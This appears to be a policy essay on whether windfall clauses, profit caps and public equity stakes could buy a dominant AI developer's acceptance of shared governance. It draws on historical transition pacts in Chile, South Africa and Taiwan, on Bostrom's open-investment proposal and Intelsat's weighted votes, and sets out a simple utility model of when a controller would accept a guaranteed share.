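# Windfall clauses, profit caps and public equity stakes as the price of shared control over advanced AI

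## The bargain: a share of the profits for a share of control

Windfall clauses, profit caps and public equity stakes are arrangements under which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) passes part of its profits to the public or another outside beneficiary. Lawyers, economists and legislators have proposed them mostly as ways to spread the wealth that very capable AI systems might create. They could also serve as terms in a larger bargain over power with the controller, meaning the person, firm or government body that decides how to build and use a dominant AI system. Under this bargain, the controller accepts shared governance, which gives people outside the controlling firm binding votes or vetoes over its main decisions. Guaranteed shares of the profits then determine what the controller and everyone else gain.

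Whether such a bargain could hold depends on what each side can do to the other if it fails. For most of history, the many have been able to do considerable harm to the few.

### Why rulers have needed people

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who spent his career studying nonviolent resistance, gave a well-known account of this dependence. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he argued that rulers have no power of their own. Their power comes from the people who accept their right to command, run the economy, staff government offices and punish the disobedient. Workers can stop work, officials can ignore instructions, and soldiers can go easy on protesters or mutiny. If enough of them do so for long enough, the ruler loses power.

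These people supply mass cooperation, meaning the work, taxes, military service and obedience that rulers have needed from the population. Because people can withdraw it, they have leverage, which is the ability to make another party worse off if that party refuses or breaks an agreement. Sharp thought that for this leverage to work, refusal had to be widespread and survive repression. It also needed organisations independent of the state, since a united ruling minority can deal with unorganised subjects one at a time.

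This dependence shapes institutions even when nobody strikes. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), states that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Citizens visibly steer a state through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's need for its citizens may matter more.

Their main evidence for what happens without that need is the rentier state, which lives off income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. The record of such states is more mixed than some writers on AI allow. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, names Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their essays *The Intelligence Curse*, cite contrary figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen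 Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, a little above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the infant rate was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's are generous because they face credible threats of revolt. Norway, which had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, did better still. So a government that does not need its people's taxes has one less reason to treat them well, but it may still do so because it fears them or because existing institutions constrain it.

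AI could weaken the fear as well. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, but that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace them all with systems loyal to one person. Strikes would then no longer stop the leader. Kulveit and colleagues add that an automated security force might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. An oil state still has to recruit guards and clerks. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on AI and poorer countries, makes a contrast with colonial rule, which was brutal but depended on people's labour. A regime that automated both its labour and its administration might leave people out.

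A company's dependence on people affects their pay and conditions. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley firms that offer engineers large salaries, stock options and free laundry because the engineers could otherwise take their skills to a competitor. A developer whose own systems did the engineering would have less reason to offer any of this.

All of this is conditional, because the Forethought scenarios assume AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025 and, for the most part, assume that governments and armies already use it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence of widespread labour-market disruption attributable to AI as of July 2026. Governments also still depend largely on people for revenue. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average OECD state's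 revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. People therefore still have most of their old leverage, which is why the timing of a bargain matters. *Position* urges legislators to pass AI taxes before governments lose the incentive to do so. The same reasoning applies to a deal with a controller, since people can get good terms only while they still have something to withhold.

### Pacts and promises

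A pact is a negotiated agreement in which power holders give up some dominance in return for guarantees. Suppose a woman owns a bakery and makes every decision in it, while her son and daughter do most of the baking. When the children threaten to leave, the family negotiates an agreement that lets them outvote her on prices, hiring and whether to open a second shop, and gives her a fixed income from the business for life. She has given up some dominance in return for an economic guarantee, which is a promise of income, property or shares that one side makes to the other as part of a pact.

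In the first bad year, the children would rather buy a new oven than pay their mother. A credible commitment is a promise that people will still have reason to keep when keeping it becomes a burden. The children's word alone isn't enough, but their promise becomes credible if the mother still owns the building and can evict them for a missed payment.

Now suppose she had kept all the decisions to herself and offered the children a third of the profits to stay. That promise is credible as long as she needs them to make the bread. If she later buys machines that bake without them, they lose their leverage, and only affection would lead her to keep paying them unless a court would make her.

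*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) puts Western elites of the nineteenth century in roughly the mother's position. They could have tried to head off revolution with money alone, but the poor had reason to expect the money to stop once the unrest had passed, so a promise to redistribute while keeping power would not have been credible. Extending the vote worked better because it changed who would set taxes in later years. In its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the same commitment problem as a reason why institutions that serve most people badly often persist.

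The precedent is awkward for any AI bargain that consists of money. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, control was what made the money believable.

### Which way the money goes

Payments in the AI bargain run in two directions, and discussions of it easily blur them.

A guarantee to the developer protects the wealth of the firm's founders and investors after they accept that outsiders can outvote them. The new voters might promise, for example, not to confiscate the owners' shares or tax the profits away. The mother's income for life is a guarantee of this sort. A payment from the developer instead commits the firm to share its gains with the public, as the mother's offer of a third of the profits would have committed her to share with her children.

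Only the guarantee to the developer can compensate a controller for losing control, since a payment from the developer is a further cost. That payment may still help the bargain, because people who expect money from a firm have some reason to leave it intact.

The best-known instruments are all payments from the developer:

- A windfall clause is a binding advance promise by an AI firm to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large, for instance above 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.
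- A profit cap limits what investors may receive and sends anything above the limit to a stated beneficiary. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, adopted one in 2019 when it created a for-profit arm.
- A public equity stake puts shares in the firm into the hands of a government or a public fund.

What companies would get in return for sharing their profits is less worked out, and rests mainly on the hope that governments would treat them more leniently. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest in *The Windfall Clause* that governments may be less likely to expropriate a firm, or to tax it excessively, if it has already promised to share a windfall. They add that people who stand to benefit might press their governments to leave the firm alone. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash (2026) calls public stakes of 1, 2 or 5 percent "political insurance",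 because giving up a little equity may cost a company less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

Neither is a guarantee, because the government promises nothing in either case. In both accounts, the firm is also paying for a better chance of being left to run itself, which is close to the reverse of shared governance. Kalash sees this danger and wants any public stake to come with a rule that it gives the firm no immunity from antitrust, liability or safety law.

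### Income without control

An ordinary share in a company combines income rights, a claim on the firm's money, with control rights, a vote or veto over its decisions. Lawyers can separate the two, as in a non-voting share, which carries only income rights.

An AI firm could give the public nine-tenths of its distributed profits without giving the public any control. In a firm with 100 shares, for example, a public fund might own 90 non-voting shares. The other ten would carry one vote each, and the founder would own six of them. The fund would collect $90 of every $100 paid out to shareholders and the founder $6, but the founder would win every majority vote.

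Even the $90 is not secure, because it depends on other people's decision to pay it. A company's directors normally decide how much profit to distribute and how much to reinvest, and voting shareholders choose the directors. If the founder prefers to spend the year's profit on data centres, the fund gets nothing that year and has no vote with which to object.

Some advocates want this separation. Kalash would cap or suspend the public's votes, because a state that steers an AI company might also steer what its models may say, and might regulate the company too leniently. A bill before the US Senate would do the opposite. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, certain AI companies would hand half their equity to a government-managed fund, with votes and board representation attached. This would transfer real control to a government body, but if Kulveit and colleagues are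 right, governments may come to need their citizens less. The votes would help the public only to the extent that citizens can still influence the body that casts them.

The Senate bill is unusual in linking money to power, since most of these proposals were written to distribute wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the windfall clause is motivated "primarily" by the prospect of extreme concentration of AI-generated wealth. They also mention the political power of AI shareholders, as one of several harms that might follow from inequality. Treating a windfall clause or a public stake as the price of shared governance needs a separate argument.

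Part of what O'Keefe and colleagues wrote counts against that reading. They expected windfall payments to ease popular pressure for drastic responses to AI, since people whose living standards hold up are less likely to do anything destabilising. Easing that pressure is a sensible aim for unemployment policy but a poor substitute for leverage, because contented recipients have no more power over the payer than before, and may have less if contentment causes unions and political parties to wither. In a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable, but they doubt that any arrangement in which those people have no power would be stable in the long run.

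A share of the profits could, however, give the public some influence. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about concentrated AI wealth partly because shareholders can turn wealth into cultural and political influence, and the public might be able to do the same. A fund with a large income could hire lawyers and auditors, or pay for campaigns against the firm that supplies its money. The value of this influence depends on how secure the income is, because a controller that can stop the payments can also end the campaigns they fund.

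Any assessment of this bargain has to establish whether a share of the profits can replace the leverage people lose when a controller no longer needs their work, taxes or obedience, and whether anyone can enforce that share once the firm would rather not pay.

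## How past power holders were paid to give way, and what made the payments last

Rulers who give up power by agreement often keep something, such as their property, their jobs or their freedom from prosecution. These guarantees go to the party giving up power, as a guarantee to an AI developer would. Political scientists have studied them mostly in countries that moved from dictatorship to elected government.

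### Agreements to hold back

*Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (O'Donnell and Schmitter, 1986) sets out the classic theory of such pacts, drawing on a research project about Latin America and southern Europe. In this account, a select group of actors makes the pact, not always in public, to guarantee each party's "vital interests". The core of the pact is an agreement that neither side will use its full capacity to harm the other.

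In an early pact with a military government, for example, the officers restore basic rights and tolerate some criticism of their policies. In return, opposition leaders promise to avoid disruption and violence, to wait before claiming the right to govern, and not to seek to punish the officers for what they did in power. In a later pact, political parties might share out cabinet posts and public jobs, keep some issues off the agenda and shut out rival parties. O'Donnell and Schmitter admit that these are undemocratic ways of reaching democracy, since a few people negotiate them and try to limit what everyone else can decide.

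Pacts arise when the sides need each other and neither can impose its preferred solution. According to O'Donnell and Schmitter, these conditions are missing when outgoing rulers are so discredited that they have nothing left to bargain with, or strong enough to dictate the new rules themselves. An AI developer that no longer needed mass cooperation might be able to dictate the rules too.

O'Donnell and Schmitter explain what pacts protect by comparing a transition to a chess game in which the players cheat and shove each other. The king stands for the property rights of the business class. That class may lose pawns and even rooks, for instance when a government breaks up large estates or nationalises the banks, but in every transition to democracy known to them, private property itself was off limits. The queen stands for the armed forces. The other players must also leave the army's existence,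 assets and chain of command alone, because a threatened army can end the game by force.

Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who contributed to the same project, doubted that anyone could guarantee a particular interest under democracy. *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* describes dictatorship as a system in which some group, typically the army, can step in whenever a result goes against it. The decisive step towards democracy comes when every group gives up that ability. Workers with the vote could then, in principle, nationalise the factories and dissolve the army. Party leaders may promise that the top rate of income tax will never pass 53 percent, but they can change their minds or lose office, and a new party that promised nothing can win the next election.

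Przeworski thought the two sides could still make a deal about institutions, which change the odds without fixing the result. He compared them to the height of a basketball hoop, which affects how badly seven-foot players will beat six-foot players. In his example, Sweden between 1902 and 1907, the Conservatives saw that more men were going to get the vote and held out for proportional representation, which they expected to stop the Liberals or Social Democrats from winning a majority. One bishop said he would rather have a wider suffrage with strong guarantees than a narrower one with weak ones.

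O'Donnell and Schmitter replied that Przeworski made democracy sound more uncertain than it is. They argued that players in existing democracies are not free to raise whatever issue they like, and that private property may be safer than it was under a dictator. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Przeworski accepts that well-designed institutions can "virtually" guarantee private ownership of industry, and O'Donnell and Schmitter accept that later majorities may undo any restriction in a pact. On both accounts, how long a promised payment lasts depends on who can later revoke it.

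### Constitutions written by the people leaving

Outgoing rulers would be foolish to rely on a pact that later majorities can revoke. Barbara Geddes, who studies how dictatorships end, took roughly this view in 1999, arguing that pacts and constitutions explain few transitions because nobody can enforce them afterwards. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue in *Dealing with Dictators* that she was too pessimistic. They accept that the opposition has every reason to promise safety and break its word later, and that democracy brings in new politicians who never signed the deal. But they argue that rulers can reduce the danger by writing the constitution before they go.

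Albertus and Menaldo give their fullest evidence in a later book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018). They list 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006 and check whether each new democracy began under a constitution that the dictatorship had written. They count a constitution as inherited only if the old regime both drafted and adopted it in years of entirely authoritarian rule. Portugal's 1976 constitution therefore counts as democratic, although its drafters did most of their work under military rule and gave officers a supervisory council.

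By this measure, 80 of the 122 new democracies, or 66 percent, inherited a constitution from the dictatorship. Albertus and Menaldo compare these democracies with those that wrote their own, using statistical models that control for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affect all countries. A second set of models also controls for the kind of regime that came before, such as military or one-party rule.

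| Outcome | Difference under an inherited constitution | Difference after controlling for the earlier regime |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with the right to vote (percentage points) | −3.6 | −3.2 |
| Government spending (percent of GDP) | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Social spending (percent of GDP) | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains (percent of GDP) | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The spending and tax figures cover the period after 1950, and the last two rows start only in the 1970s. Government spending within a country typically varies by about 4 percent of GDP over time, so a gap of 1.8 points is noticeable but not dramatic. In an earlier article covering 1972 to 2008, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracy went with more redistribution only where the old elite was politically weak during the transition, for example because it faced revolutionary pressure.

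The constitutions also seem to have protected the dictators themselves. Of 113 dictators who were the last to rule before a democratic transition, 19 suffered exile, prison or death within a year of losing office. In the book, Albertus and Menaldo estimate that a democracy with an inherited constitution was 25 percent less likely to punish its last dictator. They also report that former dictators lived 5.1 percent longer under such constitutions, but this looks like a slip, because their coefficient of 0.512 on the logarithm of years survived would mean about two-thirds longer. The survival estimate rests on only 76 people.

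These are correlations, and a dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to avoid jail without one. In the 2014 article, Albertus and Menaldo try to get around this by using state capacity and legislative strength before the transition to predict which rulers would impose a constitution. The method works only if a capable state and a strong legislature do nothing else to keep a former dictator safe, which is a lot to assume.

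The new democracies annulled 26 of the 80 inherited constitutions, 21 of them within five years of the transition. Spain replaced its constitution after one year, while Sweden kept its own for 63. The other 54 were not all lasting successes. Some may have escaped annulment only because the democracy they were supposed to restrain collapsed first. Argentina and Peru each appear five times among the 80 because their democracies kept collapsing. Other countries kept the document but amended it heavily.

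Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why an inherited constitution can survive even when most voters would gain from replacing it. Some constitutions require two-thirds of both houses of parliament for any change, and opponents of a clause may not agree on what should replace it. A government that ignores one clause also makes people wonder which law it will ignore next. Former rulers can use their wealth to fund parties and newspapers. The army backs up these protections, because a breach of the constitution gives officers an obvious moment to act together.

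Most of these safeguards are forms of control that the people leaving power kept, such as vetoes, reserved seats and command of soldiers, and almost none are payments. Myanmar's generals reserved 25 percent of the seats in parliament for the army, exactly the share it needed to block constitutional change, and still took power back in a coup in February 2021. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote, in which control made promises about money believable, except that here the people leaving power keep some of the control.

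### Chile: a tenth of the copper exports

Chile's copper law guaranteed the armed forces money for weapons. The state mining company Codelco handed over 10 percent of the value of its copper exports, and the Treasury had to make up the difference if this fell below a fixed minimum.

The levy was 10 percent of export sales, so the forces collected it however profitable Codelco was. Suppose the company exported $10 billion of copper in a year and made a profit of only $400 million before the levy. It would still have owed the forces $1 billion. A claim on 10 percent of profits would have brought them $40 million, and less if managers had found more costs to deduct.

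General Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since the coup of 1973, lost a plebiscite on another eight-year term in October 1988 and handed over the presidency in March 1990. The armed forces gave up the government but kept many privileges. According to Albertus and Menaldo, Pinochet's constitution made members of the old elite senators for life, used an electoral system tilted in their favour and let the military choose its own commander. A law from the last weeks of the dictatorship also barred later governments from cutting the ordinary military budget below its 1989 level in real terms.

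If Chile's armed forces had refused to give up power, they would have had to overturn a vote held under their own constitution. They had the weapons to try, but they were divided. The head of the air force publicly acknowledged Pinochet's defeat on the night of the plebiscite, before the government did. Refusal would probably have brought mass protest and split the commanders, though nobody can say how it would have ended.

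Chile began reserving copper revenue for the armed forces in 1958, under an elected president, and Pinochet's government later made the arrangement more generous. The new democracy kept this existing privilege, so the dates count against the idea that copper money bought the army's departure. Keeping it may have made leaving power easier for the army to accept, but the package also included command of the army and a block of friendly senators, and the effect of the money is impossible to isolate.

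The same package helped to enforce the promise. Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998, and the army staged shows of force in 1990 and 1993 while investigators looked into payments to his son. In Congress, the appointed senators and the electoral system gave the right enough votes to block most major changes. These protections were the first parts of the package to end. A 2005 reform abolished the appointed senators and let the president dismiss commanders again, and Congress replaced the electoral system in 2015.

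The copper law outlasted the senators by more than a decade. Congress repealed it in 2019, after an embezzlement scandal involving the fund, but phased out Codelco's contribution over several years. So a payment can continue for some time after its recipients lose the power to demand it, perhaps because ending it takes effort and the armed forces still need funding. The constitution has lasted even longer. Chileans have amended it many times but rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023.

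### South Africa: property, posts and pensions

In South Africa, the guarantees covered much of the white population. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, negotiated an interim constitution with the African National Congress (ANC) in 1993. The constitution gave the National Party a share of cabinet seats for up to five years after the first election open to all races. A "sunset clause" protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants, most of them white, from being replaced by the new government, and officials kept their pension rights. Owners kept their property because the state could expropriate land only for a public purpose and with compensation.

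In return, the National Party gave up its monopoly on political power. It won about 20 percent of the vote in 1994, while the ANC won almost 63 percent.

Here the guarantees do seem to have helped persuade the government to give way. It still commanded the army and the police in 1993, and could probably have held on for some years, with more sanctions, more violence and a shrinking economy. The ANC could make the country very hard to govern but could not defeat the army. O'Donnell and Schmitter expect a pact in this situation, where each side can hurt the other but neither can win outright. ANC leaders saw the guarantees as a way to get an agreement. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading Communist in the ANC alliance, proposed that it offer temporary power-sharing and protect officials' contracts and pensions.

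Several parties could enforce the promises. A new Constitutional Court could strike down laws. Officials and officers from the old regime still ran much of the state, so dismissing them all at once would have been risky as well as illegal. The provinces had their own powers, and the National Party won the Western Cape. Investors could also move their money abroad. Bedasso (2014), in *Political transition in a small open economy*, argues that a credible threat of capital flight made democracy less unpleasant for the white elite, because a majority that feared losing the capital had reason to grant tax concessions later. In his model, this works only if inequality is low enough for the poor to gain by granting them.

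Some of the guarantees lasted longer than others. The National Party left the cabinet in 1996, three years before its guaranteed place expired, after finding that it had little influence in a government with a large ANC majority. The permanent constitution of 1996 kept the protection of property, which Parliament can change only with a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. In 2021 the ANC tried to amend the protection to permit expropriation without compensation, but fell short of two-thirds. An ordinary law signed in January 2025 allows the state to pay nothing for expropriated property in some cases where this would be just and equitable.

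Albertus and Menaldo open their book with South Africa and blame the settlement for much of the inequality that followed. By their figures, inequality was higher after two decades of ANC rule than at the end of apartheid, and black South Africans earned on average one-sixth of what white South Africans did. A review of the book in *Daily Maverick*, a South African news site, also says the constitution helped white owners keep most of the arable land. But South Africa is not among the 122 transitions the book lists, so it illustrates the theory without adding to the statistical evidence. It is probably missing because they count a country as democratic only once power has passed from one party to another, and the ANC has led every government since 1994. Inherited wealth, poor schools and the ANC's own choices would also have kept inequality high under a constitution that protected property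 less.

### Taiwan: shares for landlords

On paper, Taiwan's land reform looks like the closest precedent for paying power holders in equity. Under the Land-to-the-Tiller Act of 1953, the government bought farmland from landlords and sold it to the tenants who worked it. A landlord could keep about three hectares of average rice land. For the rest, the state paid two and a half times the value of a year's main crop. Seventy percent of this came as bonds, which the state repaid with 4 percent interest over ten years, in rice or sweet potatoes or their equivalent value. The other 30 percent came as shares in four state companies, which produced cement, paper, industrial and mining goods, and farm and forest products.

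The landlord of a field that yielded four tonnes of rice a year received bonds for seven tonnes and shares worth another three. Since 1949, the law had capped rent at 37.5 percent of the main crop, or 1.5 tonnes a year on that field, so the whole payment came to less than seven years' rent. The cap had also already pushed down the price of land.

Many smaller landlords distrusted the industrial shares they received for their estates and sold them quickly at low prices, so a stake in industry probably does not fully explain why landlords accepted the loss of their land. The shares did make some landlords richer. A few large families kept theirs and became industrialists, most famously the Koo family at Taiwan Cement, which passed into private hands in 1954.

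The Nationalist government would almost certainly have taken the land even if the landlords had refused. It had retreated to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the civil war to the Communists. Its leaders came from the mainland, owned little land on the island and wanted to avoid the rural anger that had helped their enemies. Their troops had killed thousands of people after an uprising in 1947, including many prominent Taiwanese, and the island was under martial law. Landlords could complain, or try to hide land or divide it among relatives before the sale, but they had no army, free press or national vote that could have stopped the reform.

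So the shares did not secure consent to the reform, though they may have reduced sabotage, and they gave families with money and education a reason to support the government's plans for industry. Whether people can refuse affects how much they are paid. If they can, they will hold out for at least as much as refusal is worth to them. Otherwise the payer gives whatever it finds useful or fair.

The government paid the landlords' bonds even though no outside party could have forced it to, partly because of how the scheme was designed. The former tenants paid for their new land over the same ten years, also at 4 percent and in crops or their value, so the money for the bonds came from them rather than from the government's budget. Because the bonds were worth a fixed quantity of food, inflation could not wipe them out. The shares also cost the state little, since it had taken over most of the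 companies' assets from Japanese owners after the Second World War. Breaking the promise would also have made enemies of people the government hoped would invest.

### Paying for a concession or softening a defeat

Whether a payment induced a concession depends on what the recipient could have kept by refusing. South Africa's National Party could have stayed in government for a while, so the guarantees it received were plausibly part of why it left. Taiwan's landlords could have kept almost nothing, and their payment eased a loss they could do little to prevent. Chile's armed forces could have kept power only by overturning a vote while their commanders were divided, and they already had the copper money before anyone asked them to leave.

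An AI controller could be in any of these positions, depending on when the bargaining starts. A government that can still license, tax, break up or nationalise a developer can impose shared governance first and compensate the owners afterwards, much as Taiwan compensated its landlords. It may have good reasons to be generous, but it does not need the owners' agreement. Once the government has lost all of these powers, it has to offer terms that the developer prefers to keeping control, and money might not be enough.

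The historical cases also make such offers look more successful than they were, because refused offers often left no record, while deals that worked left constitutions, statutes and budget lines for researchers to count. A few refused offers are known because foreign governments made them openly. Muammar Gaddafi turned down repeated appeals to leave Libya for asylum in 2011, and his opponents killed him that year. Bashar al-Assad turned down similar invitations to leave Syria and fled to Russia only when his government collapsed in December 2024. Albertus and Menaldo consider neither refusal irrational, because neither man could trust the people who would hold power after he left.

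The statistics on the fates of former dictators have the same gap. They cover only dictators whose countries later became democracies, so they can suggest that a constitution protected those who left, but they give little evidence of how many others received a similar offer and stayed. A general who privately turned down a pension and immunity, then ruled for another ten years, does not appear in them.

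## What a dominant developer would have to be offered

The size of the guarantee a dominant developer would want in return for shared governance depends on how likely it thinks it is to win without a deal.

### When a controller would accept

Suppose a controller has a chance *p* of keeping sole control of a dominant AI system and will otherwise lose to a rival. Outsiders offer it a guaranteed share of the profits in return for binding votes over its decisions. It accepts if

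U(guaranteed share) > *p* × U(sole control) + (1 − *p*) × U(losing)

where U stands for utility, the value the controller places on each outcome.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sole control is worth $10 trillion, losing is worth $10 billion, and the offer is a guaranteed $2 trillion. With linear utility, every extra dollar matters as much as the last, so the controller compares the offer with the gamble's average payoff. The two are equal when *p*, the controller's chance of keeping sole control, is 1,990/9,990, or about 0.2. If *p* is higher, the controller refuses the offer.

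With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, so going from $10 billion to $20 billion matters as much as going from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. The guarantee would leave the controller 200 times as rich as losing would, and sole control 1,000 times as rich. The controller therefore accepts the guarantee as long as *p* is below ln 200 / ln 1,000, or about 0.77.

The same sums give the smallest guarantee that each kind of controller would take:

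| Chance of keeping sole control | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.0 trillion | $40 billion |
| 50% | $5.0 trillion | $316 billion |
| 80% | $8.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 90% | $9.0 trillion | $5.0 trillion |
| 99% | $9.9 trillion | $9.3 trillion |

A controller that dislikes risk would accept a small payment while the outcome is uncertain, but its price rises about sixteenfold as its chance of winning goes from 50 to 90 percent. At 99 percent, it wants nearly all the money, as does a controller that doesn't mind risk, so a deal with either would leave little for anyone else.

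A founder whose whole fortune is in one company is probably more averse to risk than a fund that owns a little of every leading developer. The fund can absorb one firm's defeat, so it would judge the offer roughly by its average payoff. The founder and the firm's investors could therefore disagree about the offer.

Outsiders can also make refusal less attractive. If the controller expected to lose half of the $10 trillion in tax, its threshold would rise to about 0.40 with linear utility and 0.85 with logarithmic utility. Payments from the developer, such as the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would also raise the threshold, provided the winner pays. Cutting the loser's $10 billion to $1 billion would hardly change the threshold with linear utility, but would raise it to about 0.83 with logarithmic utility. All of these measures depend on outsiders having leverage, and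 a controller that is almost certain to win may have little to fear from a tax bill.

### Reasons to want control that money does not cover

The calculation above leaves out that controllers may want control for its own sake. A founder might believe that society should develop in a particular way, or enjoy being the person who decides. If a logarithmic controller valued sole control as much as $100 trillion, it would refuse the $2 trillion once *p* passed about 0.58 instead of 0.77.

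Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, distinguishes wants that enough resources can satisfy from positional ones, which depend on having more than other people. He imagines an AI boom so large that someone with ten solar systems could meet nearly all of their personal wants, and someone with a thousand galaxies could hardly do better. A small share should easily satisfy a controller with only satiable wants, but such a controller might also be content to lose if it expected the winner to be slightly generous. This abundance doesn't help a controller that wants to be richer or more powerful than everyone else, because someone else could still have more than its guaranteed fifth.

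A developer's beliefs about safety also affect what it would accept. It may think that it is careful and its rivals are reckless, so that losing would be a disaster for everyone, itself included. Money does not reduce this fear, but shared governance might if the agreement also bound the rivals. The developer could then accept a smaller share than the table suggests. If the agreement left the rivals free, the same fear would be a reason to refuse and keep racing.

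If one developer became dominant enough, bargaining might stop altogether. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario, which it calls speculative, in which the first project to develop superhuman AI quickly automates the economy, builds an army and disarms every other military. Then *p* would be close to 1 and outsiders would have nothing the project needed, though it might still choose to hand some power back.

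### Buyouts, regulated returns and other offers

In a compensated buyout, a government or public fund buys the controller's voting shares. The market price reflects the chance that the firm will fail, so it is fair to an ordinary investor. A founder who is more confident than the market, or who enjoys being in charge, will want a higher price.

The sums are also awkwardly large. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be valued at more than $1 trillion when they go public. Two trillion dollars is nearly two-fifths of what the US federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. A government would probably have to pay in bonds or in a claim on the firm's later profits, and the founder would depend on the government's promise to pay.

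Regulated returns let owners keep their investment but limit what they can charge for its use, as many countries do with electricity networks. Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global satellite communications system in the 1960s, used a version of this. Its founding treaty, published in Britain as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required charges for using the satellites to cover the cost of the system spread over its life, the running costs and "an adequate compensation for use of capital". Members received the payments for the system's cost and the compensation for capital in proportion to their investment.

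Such a return protects investors from loss, but it pays them little for giving up a windfall. Suppose a developer has spent $500 billion on data centres and its investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere at similar risk. A permanent regulated return of 10 percent would bring in $50 billion a year, which is worth $500 billion today, the same amount they put in. To match the $2 trillion guarantee, the regulator would have to allow $200 billion a year, or 40 percent. Basing returns on capital also gives a firm a reason to build more data centres than it needs.

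Protection from expropriation is a promise by a government not to seize the firm or single it out for punishing taxes. It requires no money up front, and AI companies may already want something like it. Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in a public stake partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. But a government that gives up the power to nationalise a developer also removes one of the developer's best reasons to negotiate.

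### Bostrom's open global investment

Protecting AI companies and their investors from the host government is central to Bostrom's proposal. He wants one or more ordinary companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as capable people. Investors from all over the world, including rival states, could buy shares. The host government, which he mostly assumes is that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. He says that the world already works roughly this way, and that he offers the idea for comparison with others, without great conviction.

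The main attraction of such a deal is that the people who would have to agree to it might do so. Existing AI firms would prefer it to nationalisation. Foreign governments could share in the profits of an American company instead of racing or sabotaging it, and wealthy investors everywhere would have a reason to oppose confiscation.

It is less clear whether a dominant developer would share control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each and all have a claim on profits. One country might own up to 20 percent of the company. He would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but he also suggests that founders could receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. A founder with 1,001 of those could outvote the holders of a million one-vote shares, so the plan could protect the controller's wealth and leave it in control.

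Bostrom argues that open investment would still be more equal than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2 percent of the world's people. The comparison favors open investment because it assumes that people would own AI companies as widely as they own shares in general. Founders and early backers start with much larger stakes, and everyone else would have to buy them out or dilute them.

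These large stakes drew the sharpest objection when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, complained that the plan would legitimise a vast windfall for founders and early investors who the commenter believed had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the winners, he added, for instance with an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, but a rate close to 100 percent would be incompatible with the model.

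Under his proposal, the host government would keep the power to block dangerous products and even halt development. But he accepts that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly, and suggests that officials might then work inside the company or form a partnership with it. Shareholders might need further safeguards, he adds, if the government took this greater control.

### Intelsat's weighted votes

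Intelsat is an example of the remaining option, a share in a joint project. The United States had a long technological lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a system alone. It chose to build one with its allies, and in 1964 they signed interim agreements that gave each member ownership and votes in proportion to its contribution towards the system's estimated cost of $200 million.

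Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1 percent at the start, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. The 60.1 is probably an error for 61, because later members could together take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would have reduced a starting share of 60.1 percent to just below half.

The Americans' majority let them block any decision, but fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the choice of satellite, also required the support of partners with at least another 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it.

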